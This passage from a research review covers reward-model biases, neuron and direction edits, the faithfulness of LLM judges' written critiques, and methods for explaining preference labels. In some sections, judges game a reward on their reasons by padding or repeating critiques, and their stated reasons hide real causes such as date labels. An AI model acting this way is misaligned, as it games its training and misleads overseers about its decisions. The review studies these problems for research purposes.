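With a linear head, this edit changes the score by −(w · p)(p · h). If the head gives the direction no weight, w · p is zero and the edit has no effect. So if the edit does change the score, the head must use the direction. A correlation with human preferences cannot show this. The direction may still carry information besides length.

Removing it made the models' accuracy on school mathematics depend less on length. The table shows how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one.

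| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa's high accuracy on verbose answers disappeared, which suggests that it had been rewarding length rather than correctness. The edit helped three of the newer models considerably, but the change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

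Similar edits nearly eliminated the average penalty for expressing uncertainty, which had ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points, but they also weakened Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for direct answers when it could identify the correct one. In those cases, it preferred the direct version to the hedged one at least 93% of the time before the edit and 59% to 74% of the time afterwards, depending on the dataset. Edits also reduced a bias towards options in certain positions in a list, greatly for DeBERTa but much less for the other models. Applying the length, position and uncertainty edits together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

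Excessive agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. On one dataset, removing a direction for agreement reduced this rate for Skywork-Qwen-8B from 36.5% to 16.0%. But the edit also removed useful agreement. On questions the model had originally got wrong, it benefited from a correct suggestion 57.0% of the time before the edit and 16.8% after.

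The fifth bias was towards the writing style of particular language models. Each reward model's scores were weakly correlated with how typical a response was of one language model compared with others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37 for one pair of models. Fein and colleagues argue that style is too entangled with content for one linear edit to remove.

Fein and colleagues support the distinction between simple and complex biases with a further test. They train a linear classifier to detect an attribute, remove the direction it used, and then train another. If one direction holds all the linear information, the second classifier should have an AUC of about 0.5. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509. Classifiers could barely distinguish agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones even before the removal,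 which fits the failure of the edit. But for writing style, the AUC fell from between 0.66 and 0.85 to between 0.53 and 0.62. The results for list position, which they class as simple, were only slightly lower after the removal. This test therefore gives little reason to class style as complex.

An edit that works on a benchmark may still cause problems in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no metric calculated on a fixed distribution of test responses can distinguish an edit that removes a bias from one that shifts it to another feature or overcorrects. In one experiment, a length penalty shortened a language model's responses during training but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The penalty changed the reward score rather than an internal direction, but the proof covers both kinds of edit.

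The paper recommends checking what a language model produces when it is optimised against the edited reward. Fein and colleagues made a limited check of this kind by using each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Neurons that track style

Another method edits individual neurons throughout the network. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity was correlated with five properties: a response's length, its number of paragraphs, its overlap with the prompt, and its use of exclamation marks and bold text. They set those neurons to their median values and compared the responses again. If m is the activity of the neurons and m* is the fixed value, the new score gap is

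r(A, m*) − r(B, m*).

This estimates what the gap would be if the neurons were equally active on both responses. Researchers in causal inference call this a controlled direct effect. The estimate removes the influence of style only if that influence passes through those neurons.

In FsfairX, the 1,900 neurons that were edited, out of 2.2 million, seem to carry little of the model's bias toward longer responses. On benchmark pairs where the preferred response was shorter, editing them raised accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while subtracting a simple length penalty from the score raised it to 85.1%. The penalty also reduced accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where the preferred response was longer, which the neuron edit did not.

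The edit had more effect on GRM, a smaller reward model in which the team changed 1.7% of the neurons. When the edited GRM chose the best and worst of five responses, its best was longer than its worst 51.7% of the time, down from 54.9% before the edit. For FsfairX the figure barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.4%.

Language models trained on the edited reward models' choices mostly did better on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares responses. With FsfairX, one language model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 39.5%. The edit had not made FsfairX choose shorter responses, so a weaker preference for length is unlikely to explain that gain. The neurons most correlated with length in FsfairX may only track how long a response is, while other neurons account for most of length's effect on the score.

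## Taking a judge's written reasons as the explanation

A scalar reward model returns only numbers, so researchers have to reconstruct its reasons from edits or internal features. A generative reward model is a pairwise judge that writes a comparison of the two responses, called a critique or rationale, which gives reasons for its preference before it states a verdict. On the egg prompt, it might write that both answers give the right boiling time but A's headings make the steps easier to follow, and conclude that A is better. Developers who need a score can take it from the verdict. One method, described in *Reward Auditor* (2025), uses the model's log-probability for the "A" token.

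### The case for the written reasons

A language model generates each token from the text before it, so a critique written before the verdict is part of the input from which the model computes the verdict. A critique can also describe differences that other methods handle badly, such as a missing caveat or steps in the wrong order. Using one doesn't require choosing a reference text, a list of attributes or a rewriting model.

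Evidence suggests that writing the critique affects the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared the same judges with and without a written explanation before the verdict. Most were less consistent without it. On difficult pairs, the results of Qwen3-30B, a weaker judge, worsened by 52%, but a few of the strongest judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. The strongest judges may therefore depend least on their written explanations.

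Even when the text matters, a reader of the egg critique has to ask whether it is true of the two responses, whether people would give the same reasons, and whether those reasons produced the verdict. The answers can differ, because a judge that picked A for coming first could still write true remarks about headings that any annotator would accept. Another judge might reject B because it misread B's boiling time, and its critique would then contain the real reason for the verdict even though the claim about B is false.

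### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Developers usually train generative reward models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each output whose verdict matches the preference label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that this signal is noisy because a judge with only two options can often guess correctly. In mathematics, by contrast, a faulty method rarely leads to the right answer.

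Researchers tested judges on HelpSteer3, an NVIDIA dataset whose annotators explained their choices, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each judge's critique with the human one. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a small version of RM-R1, a specialised judge.

The team chose this measure after labelling 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini agreed with 36 of the labels when it judged the critiques directly, and with 45 when it extracted the main points of the human and machine critiques and measured their overlap. The overlap score is F1, which combines the share of the judge's points that the person also made with the share of the person's points that the judge also made.

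"Flawed" therefore means "unlike the annotators' reasons", and a flawed critique can still be true. Suppose an annotator makes two main points and the judge makes three, all true, but only one matches the annotator's. F1 is then 0.4, and the team's training procedure would give the critique no credit, since it required more than 0.5.

The choice of reference also matters. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write reference reasons, in HelpSteer3's case by merging the annotators' comments, and then checked whether each judge's critique identified the decisive points.

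| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is less than half the 26.1% that Wang, Wang and colleagues found on the same dataset. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is the least reliable, because that model wrote the reference reasons and did the grading, though Lai and colleagues checked its grading against human annotators. They argue that the low rates of other strong models show that good reasons are fairly objective. But strong language models could agree with one another for reasons that people don't share.

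Models do worse on a stricter measure. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split each human explanation into separate points and asked 19 models for five reasons per pair of responses. Even the best models' reasons matched only about 40% of the human points. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the response that people preferred. o3's reasons included that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini's reasons cited the preferred response's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading as strengths, and matched none of the four human points.

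### Training judges on their reasons

All three teams then rewarded judges for their written reasons as well as their verdicts. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct one, and a bonus if a correct verdict came with reasons that matched the reference. The other two teams gave little or nothing for a correct verdict unless the reasons also matched. The table shows how often the reasons matched the reference before and after training, using each team's own measure.

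| Measure | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human points recovered, general tasks (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human points recovered, creative writing (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Correct verdicts with matching reasons, Qwen3-8B (Lai and colleagues) | 54.2% | 55.4% | 65.4% |
| Correct verdicts with matching reasons, Qwen3-14B (Lai and colleagues) | 60.0% | 53.1% | 70.8% |

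Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse in three of the four rows. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the share of reasons praising one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Adding the reward for reasons reduced that share to 0.05%.

Verdicts also became more accurate in Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiments. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, the smaller model's accuracy was 79.1%, up from 70.0% with training on verdicts alone, and the larger model's was 82.0%, up from 75.7%. Wang, Wang and colleagues report a smaller gain. They give average accuracy over seven benchmarks as 64.8% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores they published for the model trained with that reward average only 63.4%.

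The better critiques also seem to help when the judge is used to train another model. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a language model with each judge and had four other models compare their answers. The model trained with the critique-supervised judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, although its answers were shorter. Lai and colleagues found that how often a judge gave a correct verdict with matching reasons correlated at 0.95 with the performance of the language models trained with it, while verdict accuracy correlated at only 0.37. They compared only a handful of judges, several of them versions of the same two models.

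A judge can also learn to game a reward for its reasons. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the share of human points that the judge recovered, it learned to write far too many critiques. After they switched to F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same critique.

Human critiques are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to extend a small number of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the critique reward for pairs that have only a label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, instead trained one to list the points that a good critique should make and to mark each as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique's score is

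2m / (2m + u + 2e).

If the judge matches two of three points, it scores 0.8 when it leaves out the third and 0.67 when it gets the third wrong. This method used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 without, and it did better than earlier methods across seven benchmarks.

### Checking reasons against the responses

Matching a reference doesn't show that a critique is true or that it justifies the verdict. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore check each critique against the responses. Their system, DECERT, splits a critique into claims and tests whether the cited evidence supports each one. A conclusion scores no higher than its weakest premise. A language model that has not seen the critique lists the important differences between the responses, and DECERT measures how many the critique covers.

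The last check is whether the supported claims are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion k has a weight ωₖ, and dₖ runs from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). The claims usually fix only a range for each dₖ, so DECERT takes the values within those ranges that are least favourable to the verdict. For a verdict of A, this gives

support = lowest possible value of Σ ωₖdₖ.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, and the egg critique establishes that A's clarity advantage is at least 0.5. If the critique doesn't cover correctness, B could be better on it by as much as 1, so the support for A is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.4. If the critique also establishes that both boiling times are right, correctness contributes zero and the support rises to 0.2. A shared feature can therefore belong in a justification even though it doesn't explain why A beat B.

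Sun and colleagues used these checks to choose better and worse critiques for training, including pairs in which both critiques reached the correct verdict. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, which tests subtle differences and style biases, compared with 73.5% when trained on verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, its accuracy rose from 48.3% to 52.0%. The checks don't require human reference explanations, but language models still do much of the checking, and the judge could learn their mistakes.

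### Good reasons with the wrong verdict

A judge's written reasons can be accurate even when its verdict is wrong. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested judges on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which the worse response looks better but fails to follow the instruction. They read the critiques for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 accurately described the weaknesses of the response the judge then chose.

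Asking for reasons before the verdict lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.9% to 83.1% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 63.0%. GPT-4o mini reached 78.1% when it first wrote about each response separately, which suggests that reading the two side by side had contributed to its errors.

Later evidence is mixed. On ordinary HelpSteer3 pairs, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. But they required each critique to match the human one, which is stricter than requiring it to list weaknesses accurately. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge by rewarding only its reasons, its verdicts stopped following from them.

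Many judges still pick the wrong response in adversarial pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar-Adversarial and found that their verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, averaged over both orders of the responses. A classifier trained on the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The judges' activations thus often contained information about the better response that their verdicts didn't reflect. The study measured only verdicts and activations, so it doesn't show how often current judges' written reasons are right when their verdicts are wrong.

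### Testing whether the reasons produced the verdict

A researcher can test whether the reasons affected the verdict by changing them and letting the judge continue from the changed text to a verdict. In the egg example, the researcher could cut the critique off after its first sentence, or change "both times are right" to "A's time is wrong". If the verdict never changes, the reasons probably had little influence on it.

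A change in the verdict is harder to interpret. *CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting reasoning short also removes information, which may be enough to change the answer. In its experiments on problem-solving models, rewarding models for answers that changed after such cuts led them to write less useful reasoning. The share of informative steps was 41% or 31%, depending on the reward, compared with 52% when the reward depended only on the answer. Inserting an error avoids this problem, but a judge might correct the error.

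Another way to test a judge's written reasons is to add something that may influence its choice and check whether the reasons mention it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) labelled one response as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels. It used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a judge chose the first response when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950, and how often the judge's reasons mentioned the dates.

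| Judge | Shift, factual | Mentioned, factual | Shift, creative | Mentioned, creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices of creative texts shifted by 71 points, but its written reasons never mentioned the dates. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), found no mention of any label in the reasons given by GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

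These results show that a judge's stated reasons can omit a real cause, but they are weaker evidence about generative reward models than they seem. The instructions required the judge to choose a response before giving its reason, so the written reason came too late to affect the choice. A fairer test of whether reasons affect the choice would require the judge to write its critique first.

Mentioning a hint is also an imperfect measure of whether the reasoning is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint, and that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. Genuine acknowledgement is also hard to detect. Human annotators agreed with one language model's reports that a hint had influenced the answer only 36% of the time, and with GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

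In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether putting the evidence first makes judges less sensitive to labels. Five small judges compared paraphrased summaries that carried false labels about whether a language model or an older program had written them. The researchers then revealed the true labels. Judges that gave a verdict followed by an explanation changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time. Judges that first wrote notes with quotations, then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, changed their verdicts 5–22% of the time.

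Fixing the notes seems to matter. The second group also declared far more ties, which might make its verdicts look stable, but judges that used the same criteria without fixed notes declared many ties too and still changed their verdicts at least 76% of the time. Tapwal and colleagues describe insensitivity to such labels as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

### Reasons that justify a verdict without causing it

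Someone who uses a judge may not care what caused its verdict. A reader can check a critique's claim that B gives the wrong boiling time, and the error, if real, is a good reason to prefer A however the judge reached its decision. On this view, a critique works like a proof, which readers can check without knowing how its author thought of it.

A judge's critiques can help another model write a better response. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two responses and a judge's critiques, and told it to write an improved response guided only by the critiques. On a programming test, the new responses were correct 87.2% of the time with critiques from the critique-supervised judge and 82.3% with critiques from a judge trained only on verdicts.

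Critiques can help check individual verdicts, but that does not make them explanations of the judge's preferences. There are often true reasons to prefer either response. Response A might be better organised, for example, while B answers the question sooner. A judge that always picked the first response could therefore write an accurate critique in either order, and someone reading its critiques one at a time might never notice the bias. Swapping the responses would reveal it, because the judge would then pick the other one.

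## Explaining the preference labels instead of the network

Edits, internal features and written critiques all describe a trained reward model. Researchers can also study the preference labels it learned from. If annotators usually chose answers with headings, a reward model trained on their choices will probably prefer headings too, and a researcher can predict this from the labels without running the network.

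### Why the labels might be enough

Training changes a reward model's weights only to make the recorded choices more probable. One can therefore view the network as storing a pattern that was already in the data, and explain that pattern instead. A single analysis of the labels then applies to every reward model trained on them. It also applies to language models trained with DPO, which learn from the same kind of labels without a separate reward model. Developers can use the analysis to find which pairs to fix before they pay for training.

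The view doesn't require knowing why annotators chose as they did. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that a model can learn a feature that predicts the choices even if the feature did not cause them.

### What a dataset can measure

A dataset can reveal a preference only if the paired responses differ in the relevant way. If both egg answers in every pair had headings, no number of labels would show whether people like headings. WIMHF, the method of Movva and colleagues, therefore first identifies measurable preferences, which are features that vary within pairs, and then expressed preferences, which are features that predict the annotators' choices. The first step doesn't use the labels, so a developer can run it before paying anyone to compare responses.

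Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with "diverse values". These are similar in style but differ in content, such as whether they discuss social justice or offer practical steps. The two sets of labels therefore give different information about people's values.

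### From embeddings to named preferences

WIMHF first converts responses A and B into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model and subtracts B's vector from A's. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites the difference as a sum of features. It has only 32 features per dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. An activation is positive if A shows more of the feature and negative if B does.

Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs with strong activations and describes how the responses differ. A smaller model tests the description by marking which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The team keeps a feature only if these marks correlate significantly with its activations. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when the team replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data. The average correlation over all 32 features was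 0.33, so a description captures only part of what activates a feature.

The last step fits a logistic regression to the labels for each feature j:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ),

where zⱼ is the feature's activation, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. The length term separates the effect of headings, for example, from that of the extra words that usually come with them. Two features that tend to occur together can still both receive credit for the same choices, because each regression includes only one of them.

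### How much the features account for

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Besides PRISM and Community Alignment, they used votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers; Reddit comments; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless behaviour; PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety; and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open language model.

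For five of the datasets, the team compared how well the features, the full embeddings and a reward model predicted the labels. The table gives the AUC of each, and the last column is the features' improvement over chance divided by the reward model's.

| Dataset | Features | Embeddings | Reward model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
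| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, or 84% when measured against the embeddings. On LMArena, a short list of features predicts votes almost as well as a reward model. On HH-RLHF, the reward model learned far more from the labels than the features capture. The embeddings, which cover the responses but not the prompt, already had most of that shortfall. Including interactions between prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, which closed only part of the gap.

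The features also overlap with the reasons people give. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote explanations of their choices, which WIMHF never used. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four most active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

### Opposite tastes in different datasets

The table shows some of the expressed preferences, as the change in a response's predicted chance of winning with length held fixed.

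| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% |
| PRISM | Takes a neutral, formal tone | +9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps | +17% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
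| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

Some of these preferences conflict. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users like an informal tone, but PRISM annotators dislike it more than any other feature in the comparison. Developers often mix such datasets, and a list of each one's preferences doesn't show what a reward model will learn from the mixture.

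The dislike of sustainability shows how a correct description of the labels can mislead. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely cause. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. A reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalise irrelevant remarks, or to penalise sustainability even when the user asks about it, because both rules fit the recorded choices.

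### Changing the labels

The team used LMArena's votes against refusals to test whether a pattern in the labels shapes the reward model. The pairs with the highest activations mostly contrasted a proper refusal of a toxic request with an unsafe answer, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. The team reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest activations and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% with the original labels and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark did not change significantly.

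This is much better evidence than a regression, because the team changed the labels and the network's preferences changed as predicted.

### Compressing the labels into principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) summarises the labels as a short list of written principles instead of estimating weights. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a list of principles called a constitution. The inverse problem is to find the constitution that best lets a language model reproduce existing labels.

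ICAI prompts a language model with one pair of responses at a time, along with the annotator's choice, to generate principles that would explain that choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For every pair, a language model then judges which response each remaining principle favors, or marks the principle "not relevant". ICAI discards principles that rarely apply and ranks the rest by the number of times they match the annotator's choice minus the number of times they contradict it.

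On one public dataset, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels so well that adding a constitution did not improve its accuracy. Reproducing such labels is therefore weak evidence that a constitution describes them. For this reason, Findeis and colleagues also ran a test with all the labels reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution, and with 66% on new pairs when given a constitution derived from 65 pairs. This suggests that the constitution gave GPT-4o information about the labels that it did not already have.

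ICAI also revealed differences between datasets. A principle favouring neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the PRISM choices to which it applied, but 40.8% of those from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's earlier name. Findeis and colleagues caution that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well, and that none shows how annotators reasoned.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same researchers, argues that there is another gap, because a list of principles is not yet a rule for making decisions. Suppose a constitution favours both organised answers and brief ones. In the egg example, the first principle supports A and the second supports B, and the list doesn't settle which should win.

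The team gave the same constitutions to a language-model judge and to a procedure that took a majority vote of the principles. The two agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. The judge matched the human labels 64.5% of the time, and the majority vote matched them 60.7% of the time. The wording of each principle was also ambiguous. Different language models applying the same principle agreed on which response it favoured 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% within a single model.

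Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones using cases where those principles had failed. The principles became clearer, and agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%. But the principles did not explain many more of the labels, and the judge's accuracy reached only 65.5%.

WIMHF's regressions at least show how much each feature counts. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from WIMHF and ICAI on each of five datasets, and found that 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50. ICAI missed the votes against refusals on LMArena. It tended to find broad principles, such as answering the question directly, while WIMHF found narrower ones. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, more of ICAI's features than WIMHF's remained significant when one regression included both sets.

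### What people say they value

Asking annotators what they want might be a simpler way to explain their preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with PRISM, whose 1,396 participants said how important seven attributes were to them before they rated any responses. The study covers 29,347 ratings on a scale from 1 to 100. It compares responses to the same prompt and adjusts for which language model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen.

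The table shows how much the rating changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation. The survey had covered only some of these features.

| Feature | In the survey | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Yes | +0.05 |

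Length had the strongest association, although participants had not been asked about it. Those who said an attribute mattered to them did not, on average, give more weight to the text feature meant to measure it.

This may be due to the measurements rather than to people not knowing what they value. The study measured factual content by the density of numbers and names, which had almost no relation to how factual participants found a response. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each language model, stated priorities did predict ratings. For example, people who valued factuality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others had found factual. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, so someone who rewards length may be trying to reward information.

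Specific requests were more revealing than general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Their reasons for particular choices mostly reflected their impressions of the chosen response and had little to do with measured differences such as length.

The weights in the table explain only a small part of people's behaviour. Later in each conversation, participants rated two responses from the same language model, and the weights predicted the preferred one in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. Those pairs were probably harder to predict, because responses from one model tend to be alike. On new conversations with responses from different models, a similar set of features, together with the model's identity and the response's position, predicted the preferred response in 65.8% of pairs. Adding information about the individual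 participant improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points.

### The same labels in different networks

Even a perfect account of the labels would not show what a network learned from them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined this in ten leading reward models by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

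The two models with the same preference data, one of which favoured "Freedom" and the other "Love", also differed at the bottom of their rankings. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, but it also ranked "homosexuals" near the bottom.

The team then compared all ten models with people's choices on EloEverything, a website where visitors say which of two things they rank higher. The data included 1.8 million comparisons of about 7,500 items. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 with one another and 0.29 with people's rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Five models ranked "unconditional love" first, while ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. People ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the models ranked it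 about 6,600th on average.

The website's visitors were not the annotators whose labels trained these models, so the gap between models and people doesn't show that the models departed from their labels. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of identity groups appear disproportionately in unsafe responses that annotators rejected. If so, the labels shaped the scores, much as they might teach a model to penalise sustainability. The differences between models are also hard to interpret, because most had different training data.

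Christian and colleagues (2026) removed that uncertainty by training their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same labels and settings. They tracked the scores of words for individual achievement, such as "success", and words for relationships, such as "friends". The Llama models ranked the achievement words higher than the Gemma models did, and the relationship words lower. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but levelled off about a third of the way through and did not close.

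Training on more data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference. HelpSteer3-Preference contains fewer than half that many. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two publicly available models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text and may also have preserved its biases.

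Movva and colleagues object that it is unclear how results from one-word answers extend to realistic prompts. The 2025 paper also reports a search for longer answers with extreme scores, which found similar patterns, but the search used mainly one reward model and many of the answers were ungrammatical. Questions asking for the greatest thing ever in one word are also unusual in preference data, so the labels provide little guidance and the base model has more influence. That influence may be weaker on questions like those annotators saw, but reward models' tendency to favour their own base model's writing shows that it does not disappear.

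In the relabelling experiment, changing only the labels altered the reward model's preferences. Changing only the base model also altered them in the experiment with Llama and Gemma. To find the source of a preference, such as one for headings, a developer could therefore train two base models on the same labels. If only one of the resulting reward models favours headings, the labels cannot be the whole explanation. If both do, the labels are a likely cause, but the base models may have learned the same preference from similar web text. Retraining with the relevant labels reversed would help distinguish these possibilities.

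## What pairwise data can and cannot identify

Changing the labels and retraining can show what a network learned from its data. It shows less about the people who supplied the labels, because some questions about them remain open no matter how many pairwise choices a developer collects.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls a model of preferences unidentifiable if two different settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour. If two explanations of why response A beat response B predict the same choices on every pair that annotators see, more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

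### Free constants and missing links

The predictions depend only on score gaps between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change them. If an answer about eggs scores 2.4 and an answer about taxes scores 1.9, it does not follow that annotators would like the egg answer more, because nobody compared the two.

Comparisons within a prompt must also link all the responses, either directly or through other responses. Statisticians represent this as a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two that have been compared. According to a review by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a single convention, such as making the scores add up to zero, determines all the scores only if the graph is connected. Suppose annotators compare egg answer A with B and C with D, but never compare answers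 across the two pairs. An analyst can then add any constant to the scores of both C and D without contradicting any label.

Even a connected graph may not give finite scores. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Lester Ford that finite scores exist only if, for every split of the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other. When a prompt has a single pair and a single label, the winner has never lost, so widening the gap between the two scores always improves the fit.

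A reward model avoids this problem because it uses one network to score every response, so labels on tax guides also affect the scores of answers about eggs. The gap of 1.3 between A and B therefore depends on labels for other prompts and on how the network generalises from them.

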